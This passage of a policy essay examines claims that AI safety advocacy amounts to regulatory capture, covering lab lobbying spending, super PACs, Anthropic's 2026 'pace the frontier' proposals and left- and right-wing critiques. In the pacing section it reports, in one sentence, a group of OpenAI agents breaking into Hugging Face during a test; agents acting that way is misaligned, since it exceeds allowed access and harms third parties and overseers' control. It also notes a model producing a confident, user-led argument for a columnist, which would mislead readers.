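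Yew and Judge describe open source as another way to escape rules. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, citing its importance to innovation, and the final Act exempts much of it. Google's lobbying favored open source, whereas Republican critics had presented open source as a victim of lobbying by large companies.

Yew and Judge do not say the safety work is useless. Their evidence is mostly companies' own statements, which show how an argument could delay a law but not that it did. The labs' two statements about testing can also both be true, because a test may be good enough to guide a company's decisions but too crude to write into a statute. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* offers a better test of sincerity, which is the industry's opposition to SB 1047 despite the bill's narrow scope.

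Anthropic's later conduct fits this theory less well. In 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the state transparency laws the company had supported were no longer sufficient and that governments needed a larger role. A company that only wanted to keep regulation voluntary would have had little reason to say so.

Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture*, published in August 2025, is the academic paper closest to the Republican accusation. In the abstract, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. Dickinson cites the paper for three reasons AI is vulnerable to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

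These are good reasons to be careful about how an AI regulator gets its information. The conditions they describe make capture likely, but do not determine whether it would lead to stricter or looser regulation. If officials depend on OpenAI to explain its models, OpenAI could persuade them to burden its rivals or to leave OpenAI alone.

Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and counted 249 instances. To justify them, companies and governments most often argued against regulation, saying that it stifles innovation, creates red tape or harms the national interest. The count reflects what journalists reported, not how often companies succeeded, and it includes alleged violations of existing laws, which many economists would not call capture.

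Companies might also overwhelm agencies with technical material that officials cannot check, which scholars call information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times.

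Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. They did not examine whether commenters wanted stricter or weaker rules, or whether the comments changed anything. They also note that businesses have an enormous advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. A company whose staff can meet officials in person has less need to cite sources in written comments.

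### Lobbying money

Public Citizen, a consumer group whose figures Wei and colleagues cite, found that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85 per cent of them. Federal disclosures show that the two best-known labs expanded their lobbying quickly, though their operations were small at first compared with Meta's.

| Reported federal lobbying, all subjects | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
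|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | about $3.1 million |
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | about $26.3 million |

Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, so these totals do not show what it spent on safety rules. LeCun, who worked for Meta, alleged "massive" lobbying in 2023, but OpenAI and Anthropic together reported spending $540,000 that year, less than 3 per cent of Meta's total. Lobbying disclosures leave out a chief executive's meetings with world leaders, however, and Altman had many.

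Collin McCune claimed that effective altruists' money "dwarfed" the AI industry's political spending. That is right if "the AI industry" means OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023, but not if it includes Big Tech. Open Philanthropy granted RAND more than $15 million that year, at least 27 times what the two labs together spent on lobbying, but Meta alone spent more on lobbying than RAND received in those grants. A research grant is also not the same as lobbying, even when the research reaches officials.

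### The super PACs of 2025 and 2026

The sums grew much larger once AI companies and investors began spending on elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Three super PAC networks had formed by early 2026.

| Network | Main donors | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | $125 million raised or pledged in 2025 | A light national framework in place of state AI laws |
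| Meta's committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | $65 million committed by February 2026 | State candidates of both parties who favour the AI industry |
| Public First Action and allied super PACs | Anthropic, among others | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | Candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards |

Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman formed the super PAC Leading the Future, and Meta set up its committees separately. Birhane and colleagues incorrectly describe a single super PAC formed by Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and Mark Zuckerberg. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

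These donations do not fit the view that large labs sought safety rules and investors resisted them. Critics had accused OpenAI more than any other company of wanting regulation that would protect it from competitors, yet its president, Brockman, was funding the same campaign as Andreessen Horowitz. He gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but much of his wealth depended on the company, so he presumably did not think state safety laws would help it. Meta, the richest donor, was also spending against strict rules.

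Anthropic's $20 million is easier to use as evidence of the alleged motive. The company was paying to elect politicians who would regulate its industry, and it could expect to comply more easily than some of its competitors. But the laws at issue, such as the RAISE Act, put their main duties on Anthropic and a few other large developers, so defending them would be an odd way to keep out startups.

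The donation is also the best evidence of an alliance between a lab and campaigners for safety rules. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded the Public First network, and Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards. The alliance was public, and Anthropic and the campaigners shared an aim. Anyone who calls it capture would still have to show that the aim was against the public interest. The alliance also began more than a year after the 2024 election, so it cannot support critics' earlier claims.

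### Ties between safety groups and labs

Some older ties do go back to the period that the critics described. They involve several competing labs:

- **OpenAI:** Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who then led the foundation, took a seat on its board. He left the board in 2021.
- **Anthropic:** Its early investors included Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined its staff in 2025.
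- **xAI:** Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, became a safety adviser to the company in 2023 for a salary of one dollar.

Jason Matheny's case is more relevant to Biden's order. Matheny led RAND when it reportedly helped draft the order, and he was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. He left the trust in December 2023, two months after Biden signed the order, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Trustees own no shares in Anthropic. His two roles could have supported a claim that a lab influenced the order better than anything Cruz or Schmitt said in July 2024.

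It would still be weak evidence of an alliance against startups, since the order's reporting requirements affected hardly any startups. The ties show that people in a small field knew, married, funded and hired one another. They are a reason to doubt that safety groups would judge the labs impartially, so it matters whether the groups ever opposed the labs.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the November statement

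Safety groups campaigned for SB 1047 in 2024, while most labs opposed it. Two disputes in late 2026 were more direct because Anthropic was the target.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates attacked it as weaker than the main bill Congress was already considering. Under Anthropic's draft, organisations could evaluate models without a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

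The draft is useful evidence because Anthropic wrote it for legislators rather than the public. It resembles what Henshall's sources described in 2024, in that the company's private text was milder than its public warnings might suggest. It included a power to block models, which is more than OpenAI or Meta had asked for. But officials would have had to go to court first, a requirement Anthropic would have had little reason to include if it had wanted government to hold up its competitors.

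On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. By their count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The signers included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as some people who want AI to develop faster.

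A group acting for Anthropic would not have done this just before the largest public offering in history. A sceptic could point instead to Hendrycks's work for xAI, a competitor of Anthropic that the statement could help. But that would make the safety groups partisans of different labs, whereas Sacks accused them of belonging to one network. Other safety organisations, including the evaluator METR, kept working with Anthropic, so the movement had no single attitude to the company.

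### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In 2026 Anthropic made proposals that look more like the regulatory capture Republicans alleged in 2024 than anything a lab proposed in 2024. In June Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying "to lock in its own dominance". In September he went further and called for the whole industry to slow down.

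In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies continue to train models, but more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

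The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

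The second step most resembles a cartel, since competitors would agree to limit how fast they improve their products. In most industries, that would be a serious violation of antitrust law. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had already warned in June that the law might prevent such a pause. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

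An antitrust exemption could be narrow. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress protect safety cooperation as it already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, or that officials promise to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research before condemning it. Ball proposes that a government or private body pass safety information between companies so that they don't have to deal with one another directly. These ideas suit the exchange of test results but are harder to apply to an agreement about the pace of development, which would restrict competition even if everyone involved was sincere.

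Anthropic's position in the market adds to the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei also writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for one, because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of that time, whereas current ones are worth studying. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in 2023, so he came to favour slowing down only once his company was in front.

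Critics also called the proposal marketing. Trent (2026), in the blog post *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says that "frontier" "functions like a moat" and that existential risk serves as Anthropic's marketing. Trent notes that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned days earlier, saying that the people building these systems sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Trent treats this as part of the company's sales pitch, but the resignation is better evidence against the pretext claim, because Coxon gave up a job at a company that was about to go public.

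Whether pacing would protect Anthropic's lead depends on whether the law limits how much each company can improve or how capable any model can be. Suppose the leading company's best model scores 100 and a challenger's scores 90, and each could improve by 20 points in a year. If the law lets every company improve by only 10 points, they finish at 110 and 100, and the leader keeps its 10-point advantage. If the law forbids any model from scoring above 105, both can reach 105 and the advantage disappears.

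Amodei's stated position is closer to the second rule. In August he said that developers who were catching up should remain unconstrained, and Lawfare notes that he often asks legislators to spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. His rivals Altman and Elon Musk also responded favourably to the September proposal, although their companies would have had the most to lose from a plan that froze Anthropic's lead.

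Their support is compatible with a cartel, because the leading companies could all benefit from spending less on the race. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a cartel would need to stop outsiders from catching up, and a rule that leaves outsiders unconstrained makes it easier for them to do so. His proposal would become much more suspicious if a later version put the same limits on open-weight developers and startups that were still well behind.

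In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's morals and his financial interests cannot be relied on to agree. Karpf does not accuse Amodei of faking his concern, but observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of shares. Amodei had compared the outside evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties, which an evaluator like METR cannot.

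This is a strong objection to voluntary oversight but a weaker one to the full plan, because Amodei also wants governments to make other frontier companies accept evaluators. METR also showed some independence after Anthropic gave six METR staff access in October. In November, it said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative from the published assessment because, it said, the evidence could help other developers move faster. That reason is consistent with both safety and protecting trade secrets.

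*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, proposes a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei concedes that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example for the industry works better when the company is ahead. This gives Anthropic a moral reason to pursue the same lead that its investors want, so outsiders can't easily tell from its success whether it is serving its moral aims or its investors.

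Sacrifices would be more informative. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and in the sequel he announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. A company thinking only of its position would probably not slow down before its rivals agreed to. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, so Anthropic gave up little to demonstrate good faith.

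## How AI safety came to be described as a corporate and elite agenda

By the autumn of 2026, conservative columnists commonly described AI safety as a scheme by rich companies and their friends, although lobbying records mostly show companies asking for weaker rules. The description developed from arguments investors and Republicans had made since 2023, when they began to ask who would gain from a warning about AI as well as whether it was true.

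### From the danger to the person warning of it

In 2023 Andreessen still tried to answer the warnings themselves, arguing that AI is code without goals. Judging that argument takes some knowledge of AI, while Vance's question at the July 2024 hearing required much less. Few voters can tell whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, but most have an opinion on whether chief executives look after their own companies. Cruz's three-step story and Sacks's "industrial complex" were also easy to follow because both described people and their interests.

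Hardcore Software's *Regulatory capture* turns this suspicion into a general rule that a well-positioned company begging for regulation is attempting regulatory capture, even if it seems to be acting for the good of its industry. The reason given is that the company knows more about the technology than regulators do. Under this rule, any request for regulation proves the motive, so a lab that wanted a licence to keep out startups would look as guilty as one that wanted a rule binding only itself. Companies that fight regulation also attract suspicion, so an innocent company seems to have no way to avoid it.

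The columnist Ann Coulter went furthest. In The Patriot Post's *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* (2026), she cites Stigler and says that "florid scaremongering" always comes before a regulatory gift to greedy companies. Her examples include airlines, which warned before deregulation in 1978 that new competitors would cut corners and planes would crash, and taxi drivers, who said that Uber would be a haven for sexual predators. Another is Philip Morris, which had half the tobacco market and lobbied for a law banning free samples, billboards and branded merchandise, all of which a new cigarette company might have needed.

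These examples show that companies exaggerate dangers when it suits them, but they don't justify dismissing the dangers. When Congress ended government control of air fares and routes, the Federal Aviation Administration went on certifying aircraft and licensing pilots, so flying became safer under strict safety regulation. The tobacco case is worse for Coulter's argument because cigarettes cause cancer, even though Philip Morris may well have wanted the law in order to protect its market share.

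Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, and believes its developer would announce a danger whether or not there was one. The announcement is not evidence either way, so the listener should stay at 10 per cent rather than drop to zero. Now suppose an academic with nothing to sell gives the same warning, and would be four times as likely to do so if the danger were real than if it were not. The listener should go up to about 31 per cent. Anyone who ignores both warnings because the developer profits from them loses the useful evidence in the academic's warning.

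It is still fair to ask about a witness's motive when the public has to take the witness's word. Labs run many of their tests in private, so officials often can't check an executive's claims and should give less weight to those that help the executive's company. Motive also matters in designing a rule. The quality of a rule depends partly on whether its threshold spares newcomers, and because a lab has an interest in the answer, officials have reason to read its draft line by line. They should read an investor's draft the same way.

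### Who counted as an incumbent

Vance used "incumbents" to mean technology companies already ahead in AI. Schmitt added the Biden administration to the "unholy alliance", and the Heritage Foundation's researcher added well-funded non-profits. By November 2024 Cruz was targeting a British research centre, and in 2025 Sacks extended the accusation to donors, former officials and Barack Obama.

These people and organisations shared few commercial interests. OpenAI threatened Google's search business, civil servants don't earn more when a startup fails, and charities have no market share to protect. But once critics treated them as one group, evidence against any member seemed to count against all of them. For example, a grant from Moskovitz's foundation could seem like evidence of what Altman wanted, even though Moskovitz had invested in Altman's competitor.

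The grouping was also politically useful. Many voters associate opposition to regulation with big business, so opposing regulation is awkward for a politician who wants support from people who distrust large companies. Carney (2026), in *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation*, argues against the common assumption that big business always wants to be left alone. A politician who accepts this argument can oppose a safety rule and attack Big Tech in the same speech. Critics of SB 1047 could do this even though Google and Meta also opposed the bill.

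Distrust of large companies could also lead Republicans to defend AI regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected that the moratorium could let Big Tech go on exploiting children, artists and conservatives. Sacks also presented himself as an opponent of powerful technology companies, but he thought they benefited from the state laws that Blackburn wanted to keep.

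By 2026 the labels had changed again. In the Washington Examiner article *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, Hallas (2026) reports that critics fear the safety campaign is meant to sideline American companies that favour more open models. In a column published by The Patriot Post, the conservative radio host Erick Erickson names Meta as the competitor most exposed to new rules. By his figures, Meta made more than $60 billion in profit the previous year, while Anthropic and OpenAI had never had a profitable year.

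Meta, one of the companies Republicans had complained about for years, was now the challenger in need of protection. That is reasonable if "incumbent" refers only to the market for AI models, where Meta was behind. But the usual argument about compliance costs doesn't work for Meta, which can easily afford lawyers. A rule could hurt it by making open-weight releases impossible, so critics who want to protect Meta should object to such rules rather than to audits in general.

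### Censorship and "woke AI"

House Republicans separately complained in 2024 that governments would use AI to control what people say. In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, describes two reports by a subcommittee she sat on. The subcommittee investigated what its members called the weaponization of the federal government. Its February 2024 report accused the National Science Foundation of giving universities and non-profits millions of dollars to build tools that could censor online speech "at scale". Its second report, "Censorship's Next Frontier", followed in December.

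The subcommittee's members also connected the complaint to Biden's executive order on AI. When the head of a free speech group testified, Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, entered the whole order into the hearing record, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government. Gemini's pictures of black Vikings became an example of the complaint in February 2024. That July, the Republican platform promised to repeal the order, combining this complaint with one about innovation.

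The complaints were easy to combine because both accused officials, Big Tech, universities and non-profits of using safety as an excuse for control. AI companies also use the word "safety" for very different things, which made the combination more plausible. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) examines the technical documents that leading American and Chinese developers published between 2022 and 2025. It finds that discrimination and hate speech were a main safety concern from the start, while weapons and cyberattacks received more attention in the last two years of that period. A conservative who opened a lab's safety report could therefore find tests for offensive speech close to tests for help with biological weapons.

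That overlap is a fair reason to ask what a particular safety rule covers, but not to reject rules that have nothing to do with speech. A company can test whether its model can help somebody make a virus without restricting anyone's political opinions, and a legislator can require that test without requiring one for bias.

Britain and the United States separated work on AI security from disputes over speech. Three days after Vance's Paris speech in February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not deal with freedom of speech. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Both institutes kept working on cyberattacks and biological weapons.

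Cruz continued to treat AI rules as a threat to speech. Under his chairmanship, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship* examined CISA, the cybersecurity agency that Congress created in 2018 with no votes against. The committee says that CISA went beyond protecting infrastructure by pressuring social media companies to act against lawful posts. It warns that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" will turn to AI next, and names the renamed institute and a federal programme that gives researchers computing power as tools they could use.

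This argument is about how agencies drift from their purpose, and it doesn't depend on any company's motives. Cruz's July 2024 speech described companies planning the rules with officials, whereas the CISA report describes officials pressuring companies. The committee proposes protecting speech by law before Congress considers any new AI regulation. Those protections could just as well go into an AI safety law, so the history of CISA is a better argument for drafting such a law carefully than for not having one.

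By September 2026 a single remark could contain both accusations. LaChance (2026), in *Mollie Hemingway*, quotes the conservative journalist Mollie Hemingway as saying that "they" want control after Trump leaves office, for "ongoing censorship and control", and to "keep anybody else out for decades to come". LaChance introduces the remark by complaining about Democrats who spread panic about AI. Censorship would help a political party, but keeping competitors out would help a company, so that part of the accusation fits only the labs.

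### The left's version

Critics on the left had been making a similar accusation since 2023. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training more powerful AI systems that March, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the institute was ignoring harm companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. According to these critics, talk of extinction helps AI companies because it makes their products seem powerful and draws attention to an imagined future.

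*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms through effects such as more hype and investment. Evaluating this argument requires checking whether each effect occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it distracts anyone from those harms. The paper's simpler explanation for the investment is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the resulting speed of development then made people worry about extinction. It also notes that companies show strong concern about immediate harms because those can damage their brands.

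Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's current harms. In three survey experiments, they showed 10,800 people headlines about AI, some about catastrophe and others about immediate harms or benefits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, but taking up two issues at once is harder for a committee with hearings to schedule than for a survey respondent. The review therefore leaves open whether such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' priorities.

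Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the main AI conferences. False information and discrimination were the leading safety topics, ahead of malicious uses such as cyberattacks and weapons. Catastrophic risks had therefore not displaced these present harms, at least among the categories they counted, which did not include loss of control. Addiction to AI and the loss of skills through relying on it were neglected. Only ten of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with harm to thinking or mental health.

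Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies and academics choose risks that the law already covers, that customers care about, or that are easy to measure. They also blame the industry's influence over academic research, though they admit their list of causes relies heavily on their own perception. If they are right, companies influence which dangers count as safety issues mainly by favouring convenient problems rather than by talking about extinction.

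The left's version also uses a loose category. Birhane and colleagues write of "Big AI", which includes Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. These companies disagree about open models, export controls and safety laws, and the term "Big AI" can obscure those differences as much as "incumbents" does. The study by Birhane and colleagues also shows how hard it is to identify capture consistently. Two researchers separately labelled each of its 100 news articles. Before discussing them, they had chosen exactly the same labels for only 21 articles and had no label in common for 35.

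| | Republicans and investors | Critics on the left |
|---|---|---|
| What warnings of catastrophe supposedly hide | A plan to shut out startups and open models, or to control speech | Harm that companies are already doing |
| How companies supposedly gain | Rules that burden their competitors | Hype, and weak rules on current products |
| What should happen | Few rules on developing models, and enforcement of existing law | Binding public rules and independent audits |
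| Who should have less influence | Large labs, officials and safety groups | Large companies, including investors who lobby against rules |

Birhane and colleagues also want more investigative journalism, declarations of conflicts of interest, and a role for civil society groups and labour movements. They list the complaint that rules amount to censorship among the industry's own narratives, so each side accuses the other of repeating what companies want people to believe. The two sides' demands overlap slightly on transparency. Birhane and colleagues want governments to reveal more about how companies influence rules, and Cruz's committee wants federal agencies to disclose more about their contacts with private organisations, though only where speech might be affected.

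### What the accusation changed

The language of Congress and the government certainly changed, though it is much harder to show that the accusation of capture caused the change. In May 2023, Lindsey Graham pressed witnesses to accept licences for AI, and nobody treated this as a betrayal of Republican principles. By 2025, Cruz's committee was writing about "so-called harms", and Vance began his Paris speech by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

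Trump's return to office is a simpler explanation for the repeal of Biden's order. His party had promised the repeal three days before the hearing where Vance raised concerns about incumbents, and its platform didn't mention incumbents. Competition with China also gave politicians a reason to stop talking about restraint, especially after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. Birhane and colleagues found that the national interest, including the "AI race", was among the three most common narratives in the articles they studied.

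Industry money is a weaker explanation for the early change. The super PAC network funded by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman began only in 2025, after Trump had revoked the order. Musk gave far more in 2024, about $250 million to groups supporting Trump, according to Birhane and colleagues. But he had endorsed SB 1047 that summer, so his record doesn't suggest that he was paying for an end to safety rules.

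Media coverage may have made the capture accusation easier to believe, because a reader who mostly hears about the dangers of AI from the people selling it might reasonably conclude that safety is a corporate cause. One study that Birhane and colleagues cite found that 67 per cent of the people quoted in the New York Times' coverage of AI represented technology companies, and 6 per cent represented civil society. But the study did not measure what readers believed, and no study has separated the effect of the capture accusation from the other causes.

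Safety advocates' own accounts suggest that the accusation stuck. Mowshowitz spent much of his reply to Sacks on what labs and donors wanted, and Amodei also answered the charge in an August 2026 post. Both had reasons to present themselves as unfairly accused, so their behaviour is better evidence than their accounts. Amodei now regularly points out that the laws he supports exempt smaller companies.

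The accusations had their clearest effects on the text of bills. Wiener narrowed SB 1047 after critics said it would burden startups, and SB 53 later exempted small companies from its main duties. Legislators could address concerns about a rule's effect by rewriting a threshold. They had no similar way to address the claim that Altman or Amodei had bad motives, which critics continued to make after the exemptions were in place.

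The accusation also did not prevent regulation. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI because it feared what they could do in cyberattacks, even though Republicans had heard for two years that such fears were a lobbying tactic.

### The same charge for opposite purposes

The accusation became more common in September 2026, after Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026), in the Washington Examiner, argued that Anthropic can't afford to lose its "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) claimed that the company's allies were behind organisations that warn of AI's harms. "Allies" could mean many things, and at least one prominent group of this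 kind, the Center for AI Safety, publicly attacked Anthropic that November.

Erickson's column offers more evidence than most. He points out that Amodei calls for outside audits in his essay but doesn't mention product liability. Erickson argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit, while liability grows with what a product does and would cost Anthropic more. This is sound economics, but Anthropic had asked California in 2024 to hold developers liable if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. Erickson's position is also closer to that of Hawley, who wanted people to be able to sue AI companies, than to that of the investors who fought SB 1047 partly because of its penalties.

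Other parts of the column are weaker. Erickson says the people who own Anthropic also fund the movement to regulate it, but his examples are Tallinn and Moskovitz, two early investors in a company that also took large sums from Amazon and Google. He reports that 76 per cent of sampled accounts that reposted Jacob Coxon's resignation were foreign, which is unsurprising on a platform with most of its users outside the United States. His observation that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for no more than four months is more useful, because Coxon probably gave up less than a long-serving employee would have, but none of these points bears on whether Coxon's warning was correct.

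At the end Erickson reveals that Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote nearly all of the column and concluded that the events looked like "a well-orchestrated campaign for regulatory capture". This is not an independent second opinion, because he had asked Claude to connect the events, and a model will often produce a confident argument from whatever material its user supplies.

Two days before Erickson's column appeared, the left-leaning magazine The New Republic published Noah's (2026) *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* under the label "regulatory capture." Noah calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. He and Coulter both suspect that the labs want to write their own rules, but only Noah takes the danger seriously, so he concludes that the public should have better rules, while Coulter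 concludes that it needs none.

A government that followed Noah's advice would still need to know what the newest models can do. Unless it hired its own testers and gave them access, it would have to get most of that information from Anthropic and OpenAI.
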